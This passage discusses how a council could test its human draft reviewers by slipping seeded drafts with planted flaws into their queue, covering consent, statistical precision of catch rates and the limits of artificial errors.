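Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method for routine quality checks. They gave the inserted cases fictitious names and revealed that a case was fake only when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case. A council could do something similar by occasionally slipping a seeded draft, with a realistic request and file, into the normal queue. Its reviewers would also need to consent, and one person would need to keep a list of the seeded drafts and stop each one before it reaches a committee.

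The results come in slowly. If six reviewers each get one draft a month with one seeded flaw, the office has 72 results after a year. If the reviewers catch 50, the 95% interval for the team's hit rate is 58% to 79%, which is precise enough to be useful. A single reviewer who catches 8 of her 12 has an interval of 39% to 86%, so the office shouldn't use these figures to decide who gets promoted. It also needs to count how often reviewers flag real drafts that turn out to be sound.

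This solves the problem of people knowing they are being tested, but the flaws are still artificial. Litvak considers this the most important limitation of his benchmark, because planted errors may not resemble natural ones, and nobody knows how common each natural kind is. For example, a test could have too many wrong dates and too few missing powers, which would make a reviewer who is good with dates look better than she is.

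An office can reduce the mismatch by basing its seeds on flaws from its own past, such as a penalty that a court struck down or a clause that hosts kept misreading. But these include only the premises that somebody eventually noticed. To find some of the others, the council could ask an outside lawyer to spend a few days looking for hidden premises in a random sample of by-laws it has already adopted, then compare her list with what its own reviewers wrote at the time.
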